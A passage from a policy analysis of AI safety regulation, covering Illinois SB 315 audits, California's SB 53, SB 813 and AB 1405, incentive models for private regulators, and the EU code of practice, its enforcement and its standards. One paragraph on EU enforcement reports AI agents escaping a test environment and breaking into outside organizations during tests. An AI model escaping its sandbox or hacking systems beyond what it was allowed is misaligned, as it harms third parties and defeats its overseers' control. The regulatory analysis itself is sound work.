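The audits are Illinois's main addition. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. Auditors must have experience in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. They get access to the materials they need, check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then posts a summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

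The auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company that follows a weak framework can still receive a clean report.

Some accounts overstate how far Illinois went beyond California. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to offer anonymous internal reporting, send monthly updates to the employee who reported a concern and give directors quarterly summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists all three as Illinois improvements on California's whistleblower rules.

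### A framework that each developer writes itself

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer describes its own approach to each subject. No official approves the framework, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. But the developer must follow its framework, and a large developer that doesn't can face a civil penalty.

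Critics can argue that California adopted the industry's own standard. The legislature found that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to write and publish such frameworks. A law that requires companies to do what most of them already do adds little burden and may reduce pressure for something stricter. A company can also weaken its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

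Supporters can reply that developers can easily abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, and that SB 53 makes it a legal duty. According to the same finding, not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who assess such risks if they report a serious danger. If one of these employees proves that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

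Both arguments are sound, because SB 53 is stronger than no law but weaker than SB 1047. Its main weakness in enforcing companies' promises is the small penalty. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue, and for larger companies it is a much smaller share. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a lawyer who knows that the state can fine a client for missing a specific commitment will recommend vaguer wording.

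Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this problem. Journalists, customers and rivals can compare them, and a company that replaces a clear commitment with a vague one has to explain why.

### What the thresholds do to competition

The revenue threshold makes SB 53 a poor tool for keeping small companies out of the market. In the earlier entry-cost example, an incumbent never gained from a rule that exempted its small rival. SB 53 comes close to exempting small developers. If the lighter duties it places on them cost the rival 3 out of an expected 15, the rival still enters.

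The rule can still be harder on the smallest companies above the threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.025%. Neither share seems large enough to drive a company out of the market, but a high fixed cost, such as extensive mandatory testing, would widen the gap.

Adding a revenue threshold weakens Ball's objection that compute thresholds will soon cover ordinary developers. A small company that crosses 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties, and the civil penalty applies only to large developers. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

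The revenue threshold weakens the law's safety protections because a company's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its models are. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train a model as capable as its rivals' without publishing a framework. The legislature accepted this risk, acknowledging in its findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that California may then need another law.

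### What the companies asked for

The companies' requests show a mixture of success and failure.

| Who asked | Bill | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 | Reject the bill | Newsom vetoed it |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Leave the subject to the federal government | Newsom vetoed it, but California passed SB 53 a year later |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Drop the new agency and penalties before harm | Largely met before the veto |
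| OpenAI | SB 53 | Accept compliance with European or federal arrangements | Partly met, for federal incident-reporting rules only |
| Anthropic and others | SB 315 | Clarify auditors' qualifications, audit contents and protection of company secrets | Met |
| California Chamber of Commerce | SB 813 | Address the limited expertise of a planned standards commission | Legislators removed the commission |
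| Business Software Alliance (2026) | SB 813 | Do not create a state system for approving auditors | Not met |
| Anthropic | Rules in general, June 2026 | Mandatory tests, with power to block unsafe models | Not met in SB 53 or SB 315 |

It is hard to tell who influenced the amendments to SB 315, which addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency, according to the Daily Herald. Legislators also delayed some duties, including the audits, until 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. Clearer qualifications for auditors probably improved the law. The delay helped developers but also gave auditors time to prepare.

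OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315. Trade groups criticized it over liability, standards and effects on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Companies that already publish frameworks may find an annual audit cheap and prefer it to rules that could stop a release.

Anthropic's later position is harder to explain as an attempt to reduce its own regulatory burden. In 2024 the company said governments, academics and industry should develop third-party testing gradually. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models with airplanes and called for mandatory testing of any model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other three. Authorities would block or reverse the release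 of models that failed.

Rules like these would cost Anthropic more than SB 53 does, but they might cost a newcomer even more. A threshold based on compute alone would make a small company pay the full cost of testing, which could benefit an incumbent, as in the entry-cost example. An exemption or subsidy for small developers would remove most of that concern, although an exemption would leave some capable models untested.

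### Who may audit, and who pays

California tried to create a market for auditors with two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor. AB 1405 sets rules for who may sell certain audits. SB 813 lets the state recognize expert auditors, called independent verification organizations.

Under AB 1405, the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may perform audits covered by the law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors pay a yearly fee, and the public can report misconduct. An auditor may not have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Accountants regulated by the state's accounting board are exempt from some of these rules if they meet certain conditions.

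The cost of registration could keep smaller auditors out. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors split that cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small group of safety researchers. The legislature also appears to have relaxed one safeguard. The earlier bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, whereas the summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

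Legislators cut much more from SB 813. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version would have let private bodies certify AI models, and courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had exercised reasonable care. This resembled the plan by Ball, who was then a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill. Legislators later removed the presumption, and by the summer of 2026 the bill instead created a seven-member commission to write safety standards.

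The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission could not have enough expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned of a patchwork of conflicting state rules. On August 24 legislators amended the bill to remove the commission and its duty to develop standards. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the change but still opposed the bill as premature.

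The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how to approve verification organizations. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The company under assessment may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's announcement of the signing.

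The case for removing the commission is reasonable, because the Chamber's point about expertise applies to any small body with such a broad task. But no public body now has to define what a safe system is, and that requirement was the part of the bill most likely to improve safety.

Taken together, the industry's arguments would also postpone audits indefinitely. In a letter on AB 1405, four trade groups, including TechNet and the Chamber, wrote that AI auditing lacked standards, resources and rules for auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee concluded that these gaps, rather than a lack of interest, were the main obstacle to mandatory audits. But TechNet then opposed SB 813, which would have supplied some of the missing standards, and the Chamber opposed it unless amended. The Business Software Alliance argued that California should not approve auditors before deciding where audits are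 necessary. If legislators accepted both arguments, they could not require audits until auditors were available, and could not approve auditors until they had decided where to require audits.

OpenAI supported mandatory audits in Illinois, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association it belongs to, wrote a letter opposing a voluntary system in California. The Alliance has more than 40 members, so the letter does not prove that OpenAI agreed with the Alliance.

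### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a more demanding form of the idea behind the 2025 version of SB 813. Governments would require companies to buy regulation from licensed private firms. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be subject to such a system. They first published the proposal in 2019.

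They argue that current regulation has two failings. The first is a technical deficit, because legislatures and agencies struggle to turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough. Governments often respond by leaving the details to industry standards bodies. This creates the second failing, a democratic deficit, because those bodies then make political choices, such as how much risk to accept for faster innovation.

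Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators develop methods for achieving it and must show that the methods work to get a license. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government audits the regulators and can withdraw their licenses. In banking, for example, a private regulator might require continuous automated sampling of transactions. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools than a government agency would build, and they think the same regulator could obtain licenses in several countries.

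This plan depends on the state setting an outcome and companies having to buy the service, and California's law requires neither. Illinois requires the purchase, but its auditors check whether developers follow their own frameworks, not whether they meet a level of safety that the public has chosen. Neither state has therefore tested the plan.

Competition among regulators can also weaken safety, because companies may choose the most lenient regulator and regulators may relax their standards to attract customers. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking regulators' results, which requires some of the technical expertise that they believe governments lack. Accident rates are fairly easy to check, but a government cannot wait for enough catastrophes to calculate their rate.

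### How to keep a private regulator vigilant

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. In its model, AI companies compete to be first with a valuable new system, and a company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. Regulators first decide whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see that choice before deciding how careful to be. Some companies always act safely, some never do, and others act safely only when a competent regulator is watching.

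A simplified version shows why the payment rule matters. Suppose a regulator that invests in detection loses 1 before any government payment, while one that does not invest breaks even but never catches anyone. The government can pay 3 per company, and the companies act safely only under a regulator that invests.

| Payment rule | Regulator invests | Regulator does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in every case | 2 | 3 |
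| 3 only for catching unsafe behavior | −1 | 0 |
| 3 unless the regulator misses unsafe behavior | 2 | 0 |

A flat payment gives the regulator the same money even if it does nothing. Paying only for catches, which Bova and colleagues call bounty incentives, fails because a good regulator deters companies and then has nobody to catch. The third rule, which they call vigilant incentives, pays the regulator when the market is safe but withholds the money if the regulator missed something it should have found.

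The third rule works only if the government discovers enough of the failures, which in this example means more than a third. If it finds half of them, a regulator that does not invest earns 1.5 on average, still less than 2. If it finds a quarter, that regulator earns 2.25, and not investing is again the better choice. The researchers likewise conclude that vigilant incentives require a strong public capacity to monitor AI companies.

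The model is not based on data, and it assumes that companies can see how much effort a regulator makes. It also matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies look for a lenient one. When the risk of disaster is low, deterring unsafe behavior can slow useful work for little benefit.

In California and Illinois, developers hire the auditors. California bans payments that depend on the result, which prevents a developer from buying a clean report, but a fixed market fee resembles the flat payment in the first row. The closest thing to a vigilant incentive is that auditors could lose state approval, and with it future customers, but this matters only if officials find bad audits.

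### Regulating uses or models

Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how a system is used is part of a wider argument that governments should regulate uses of AI instead of the models themselves. A chatbot that screens patients needs different rules from one that corrects grammar, and the company that builds a medical tool knows more about patients than the company that trained the model. Ball does not reject use-based rules, but he thinks that they can easily become onerous and that even good ones would not be enough for frontier AI.

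In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that weak rules can also make AI less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and does the first safety work, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

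Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 1, which maximizes its profit. Final safety is then 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
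| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 from the specialist | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 from the specialist | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| 2.4 from the specialist | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 from the developer | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 from the developer, 2.4 from the specialist | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

When the law requires a safety level of 1.9 from the specialist, the developer can stop doing safety work because the specialist must reach 1.9 anyway. The developer still receives its half of the revenue, 3.8, and pays nothing. The specialist does all the work at a cost of 3.61 and keeps 0.19. The rule lowers final safety from 2 to 1.9 and moves most of the profit to the developer.

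In this example, the harm occurs only when the minimum lies between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5 the developer earns more by continuing its own work. Above 2 the specialist would lose money unless the developer contributed something, so safety rises. A strong rule on uses can therefore work, but here it leaves the specialist with no profit, and any extra cost would drive it out of business. Requiring suitable levels from both companies raises safety and leaves both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

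Laufer and colleagues show that this backfiring effect occurs in a wide range of cases, as long as the developer would do some safety work without a rule and the specialist would make a profit. It also occurs in a version of the model where companies invest in performance as well as safety. The result depends on customers paying for safety. They have good reason to pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but much less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack on strangers. For catastrophic risks, the developer may therefore have little voluntary safety work to withdraw, and the case for regulating the developer directly rests on the harm to people who are not part of the sale.

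The result weakens the argument for regulating only uses, especially when a large developer makes that argument. In every row where only the specialist faces a rule, the developer earns at least as much as it would with no rule, and sometimes much more. The developer could sincerely believe that governments should regulate uses and still gain from shifting the work to its customers.

The state laws take the opposite approach and regulate the developer. In the model, a minimum of 1.2 for the developer alone raises final safety to 2.2 and slightly lowers the developer's payoff. But SB 53 sets no minimum. A developer that wrote its current practice into its framework would still add 1, and final safety would stay at 2. If it voluntarily promised 1.2, it would earn 2.96 instead of 3.

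## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union appointed outside experts to write a common code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT), whereas California lets each frontier developer write its own safety framework. Companies lobbied hard against parts of the code during drafting and obtained softer rules on discrimination and copyright, but the final text still requires more of the largest developers than California's SB 53 does.

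### What the AI Act leaves open

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document the model, share information with authorities and with businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

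Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it has no revenue test.

The Act does not specify which tests are good enough, how quickly a company must report an incident or who should check its work. Harmonised standards could, but they take years to write, so the Act provides for a code in the meantime. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says in its investigation *Coded for Privileged Access* that negotiators also used the code to postpone a political dispute. During a 36-hour session in December 2023, the negotiators weakened most of the binding duties for general-purpose models and left safeguards for fundamental rights and copyright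 to the code.

The code is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

### Who had access to the drafters

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair four working groups. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). They missed the May 2025 deadline and delivered the final text on July 10. The Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), gives a figure of more than 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, which worked with the German group LobbyControl, says that number refers to expressions of interest and that the Commission approved nearly 400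 organizations.

Their investigation, published in April 2025, relies on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. It found that companies developing the models could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. About 350 other organizations, including rights groups, academics and small businesses, could not attend, and the investigators' sources said the organizers never sent them the promised minutes.

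The other participants joined large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Deadlines for requesting a speaking slot could pass before participants had seen the document under discussion. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to the rights organization Article 19, the organizers told them at that stage that only minor changes were still possible.

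Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but a company with a private meeting and a large policy team can influence the code without many seats in the plenary. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. The developers also had technical knowledge that the chairs needed. Neither point explains why the other participants could not read the minutes of the private meetings.

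The investigators also questioned the industry ties of the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had a contract with Microsoft to promote its Copilot assistant in French companies. Accenture, a partner of several model developers, had bought the second firm, Intellera. The third organization, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. Insiders said the consultants organized meetings and summarized written comments, which gave them some influence over what the chairs read but no power to write the code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

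The Commission had not replied when the investigation appeared. In June the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, and claimed that the Commission had still not responded, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission said publicly that independent experts had written the code with input from every kind of participant.

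Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the closing weeks of drafting. Members of the European Parliament then wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

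### What changed between the drafts

Access alone does not prove influence, but the successive drafts can be compared with what the companies requested.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that signatories must assess | Optional, unless foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities | Not among the four risks that are always mandatory, but signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for others |
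| External evaluation | Assessment by independent experts | Required before release unless the model is safe enough | Required unless the model is as safe as an earlier one or no qualified evaluator is available |
| Copyright in datasets from third parties | "Due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No specific measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of service |

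The four risks that remained mandatory are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Google and Microsoft had both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" optional. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as proof of coordination, though both companies could have copied the wording from a trade association.

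The conditions the chairs attached reflect their legal justification. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Much discrimination does not fit that definition, since a simple program for sorting job applications can also be biased. But the definition also covers harm to fundamental rights, and a bias in one widely used model can spread to thousands of employers at once. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that developers would decide for themselves which discrimination was foreseeable. The final text partly addresses her objection by requiring a structured search for risks beyond the four, including risks to fundamental rights, but developers still conduct that search themselves.

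A non-profit representative told the investigators that industry also resisted external evaluation, though much less than it resisted the copyright rules. The code still requires external evaluation, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. For example, if a company has fully assessed one model's ability to assist cyberattacks and a later model scores no higher on the relevant tests, the company need not hire outsiders to examine that risk in the later model. The second applies if the company searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified.

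Both exceptions have a practical reason. Few organizations can test frontier models, and repeating the same evaluation for every small update would use up their time. The danger is that the company itself chooses the benchmarks that show the two models to be similar and judges whether an applicant is qualified.

The companies fought hardest over copyright. Google and Microsoft argued that the early drafts would reverse the burden of proof by making them show they had complied. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. The European Writers Council wanted developers to list every work they had used, since authors cannot otherwise check whether a company has respected their refusal to let it use their work.

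The argument for softening the duty on third-party datasets is that a developer may be unable to trace the rights to every text in a collection someone else assembled. The Commission had also promised, after public criticism from Meta and Google, that the code would not impose "any extra burden". A duty to make "reasonable efforts" would have met the concern about tracing rights. Dropping the measure instead left rights holders with little beyond the Act's general requirements and ordinary copyright law.

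The investigation ended before the final text appeared, so it does not cover the chairs' later change, which made the rule on infringing output firmer again after the third draft. That change is one reason to be careful with the claim, which Abeba Birhane and co-authors also make, that industry diluted the code. Another is that some changes between drafts corrected wording that went beyond the Act.

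### The demanding duties that survived

Signatories with the most advanced models must write down in advance what level of risk they will accept. They must assess a model's risk before release and may not go ahead if it exceeds that level. They also commit to protecting unreleased models from theft.

Developers must send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm: two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California's usual reporting limit is 15 days.

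Like SB 53, the code has the weakness of letting developers choose the level of acceptable risk. But the AI Office can challenge that choice, and developers must have outsiders test most new models. Several large developers had published frameworks before the code existed, so extra safety is more likely to come from external evaluation and reports to a regulator.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, still found the final code too prescriptive, while the members of Parliament thought it narrowed the Act. Complaints from both sides do not show that the chairs struck the right balance, because either group could be mistaken.

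### Signatures and the campaign for delay

The companies also had leverage because they were free not to sign. One civil society participant said that without their signatures the code would be "a joke". The Commission therefore had a reason to make concessions to get them to sign, even if no official ever discussed a trade.

Most large developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice is consistent with the drafting process, in which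 copyright met more resistance than safety.

Other companies tried to postpone the law itself. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in its main obligations. The American government's mission to the EU had already written to the Commission in April, criticizing the code as too burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the Act.

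The Commission refused to pause the rules for general-purpose models, and they began to apply on August 2, 2025. The EU did later postpone the separate duties for high-risk AI systems. Mistral signed the code even though it had asked for the pause, so signatures are poor evidence that the companies got what they wanted.

### Who paid for the concessions

The safety chapter's costs fall on few companies. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said the Commission had sent its safety questions to about ten firms with the most advanced models. A well-funded newcomer would have to meet the same duties as soon as it trained a large enough model, even if it had no customers. The code could therefore help incumbents, as in the entry-cost example. Their lobbying gives little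 sign that they sought this, since they asked for lower costs throughout.

Corrosive capture is a better description of the copyright changes. The companies asked in writing for weaker duties, the next draft contained them, and most of the harm fell on authors. This partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test. It is unclear whether the changes went against the public interest, because people disagree about how much control authors should have over AI training, and rights are difficult to trace. The two companies also plausibly influenced the changes on discrimination, but the Act's definition gave the chairs an independent reason to agree. The evidence for capture is weakest on safety, because the most burdensome duties survived.

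### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not penalize anyone. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes its approach in that period as very cooperative. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

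A fine can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million, which could exceed a startup's entire income, though the Commission may fine less.

The Commission's procedural rules, the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), give it far deeper access than the state laws give state authorities. It can demand a model's source code and weights and tell the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with providers in the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it can order interim measures on initial evidence of a breach, before opening formal proceedings.

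The EU used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to August 24, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. About ten of the requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The others concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

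Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm commentary, describes the requests as legally binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also reports that companies had to answer. The title is confusing because a company may ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, but a different article of the Act governs requests about general-purpose models. Mondaq adds that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines.

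In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited without independent verification in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

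The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that it covers these incidents, and four members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, see a gap in the law. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission can also cite the Act's requirement that providers of the riskiest models address risks arising from development. If the exemption prevails, the law will be weakest at the stage when these accidents happened, and even under the official's reading the Commission can punish an escape but may struggle to demand precautions beforehand.

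Enforcement also depends on expertise. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. An open letter from three research and advocacy organizations, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. If the regulator cannot check what companies submit, the provisions the chairs preserved in the text could fail in practice. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, which makes fines politically riskier.

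Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. It had not done so by early December, when Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

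## European technical standards for high-risk AI

The code of practice applies only to general-purpose models. For AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls critical infrastructure, the EU relies on harmonised standards. The Commission wanted them in 2025, but the first one took legal effect in October 2026, after the EU had postponed the duties it covers.

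The Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an "acceptable" level, but it does not define that level.

### How a standard acquires legal force

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which bring together Europe's national standards bodies, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the Commission passed over ETSI, a third European standards body, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

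CEN and CENELEC created a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts in its five working groups write the drafts. Their choice of verbs has legal consequences, because "shall" creates a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. Each draft then goes through a public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments and vote. They normally vote again on the finished text.

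The Commission assesses the adopted standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only then. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may respond by keeping, restricting or withdrawing the reference.

The first standard to complete the process, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), describes a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the law. The dates below come from Smith's commentary in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules.

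| Step | Who acts | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023 |
| Approval of the project | Standards bodies | October 2024 |
| Drafting | Experts in a JTC 21 working group | To October 2025 |
| Public enquiry and first vote | National standards bodies | October 30, 2025, to January 22, 2026 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed June 11, 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | July 12, 2026 |
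| Legal effect after citation | Commission | October 14, 2026 |

The process took 41 months, including 17 before the project won approval. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described the text in July as the first harmonised standard for the Act, but companies could not rely on it in law until October.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and that about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025. They found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fit together. The Commission had previously used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess draft standards, but it uses its own staff for AI. This avoids a possible conflict of interest, since Ernst & Young has people on JTC 21.

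Following a harmonised standard is optional. A company may use its own methods, but it must then document them and prove that they meet the Act's requirements. For most high-risk systems, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a product may go on sale without an outsider checking how well the company followed the standard. Certain biometric systems need an outside assessor.

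### Who attends, votes and pays

Experts usually join JTC 21 through a national standards body, which charges companies a membership fee. A committee in each national body agrees on the country's position, and a delegation takes it to JTC 21. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees, while a small German company can normally join only the one at DIN, the German body.

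EU law gives four organizations the right to take part in standard-setting on behalf of groups that standards bodies used to neglect. Small Business Standards represents small firms, ANEC represents consumers, ECOS represents environmental interests, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers. None of them can vote. Smith counts 17 organizations with partner or liaison status, which allows them to comment on drafts.

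Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. The Commission gives the four organizations yearly grants averaging €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. However, this money covers their work on all kinds of standards. Companies also help pay for the committee's meetings. Microsoft co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November.

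Outsiders cannot read JTC 21's minutes, agendas or working papers, and even the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cited the standards bodies' code of conduct as a guarantee of transparency. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the same code as a promise not to reveal other participants' identity or affiliation. The full rule is narrower. It concerns the use of information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent.

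The public enquiry is open to anyone, but reading the draft can cost money. DIN (2026) sold the German edition of the quality management draft from €149.80, although the full English text was available on the Greek standards body's website. DIN accepted comments until April 20, 2026, almost three months after the European enquiry had closed, so it is unclear how much German comments could still change the draft.

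### Counting the committee

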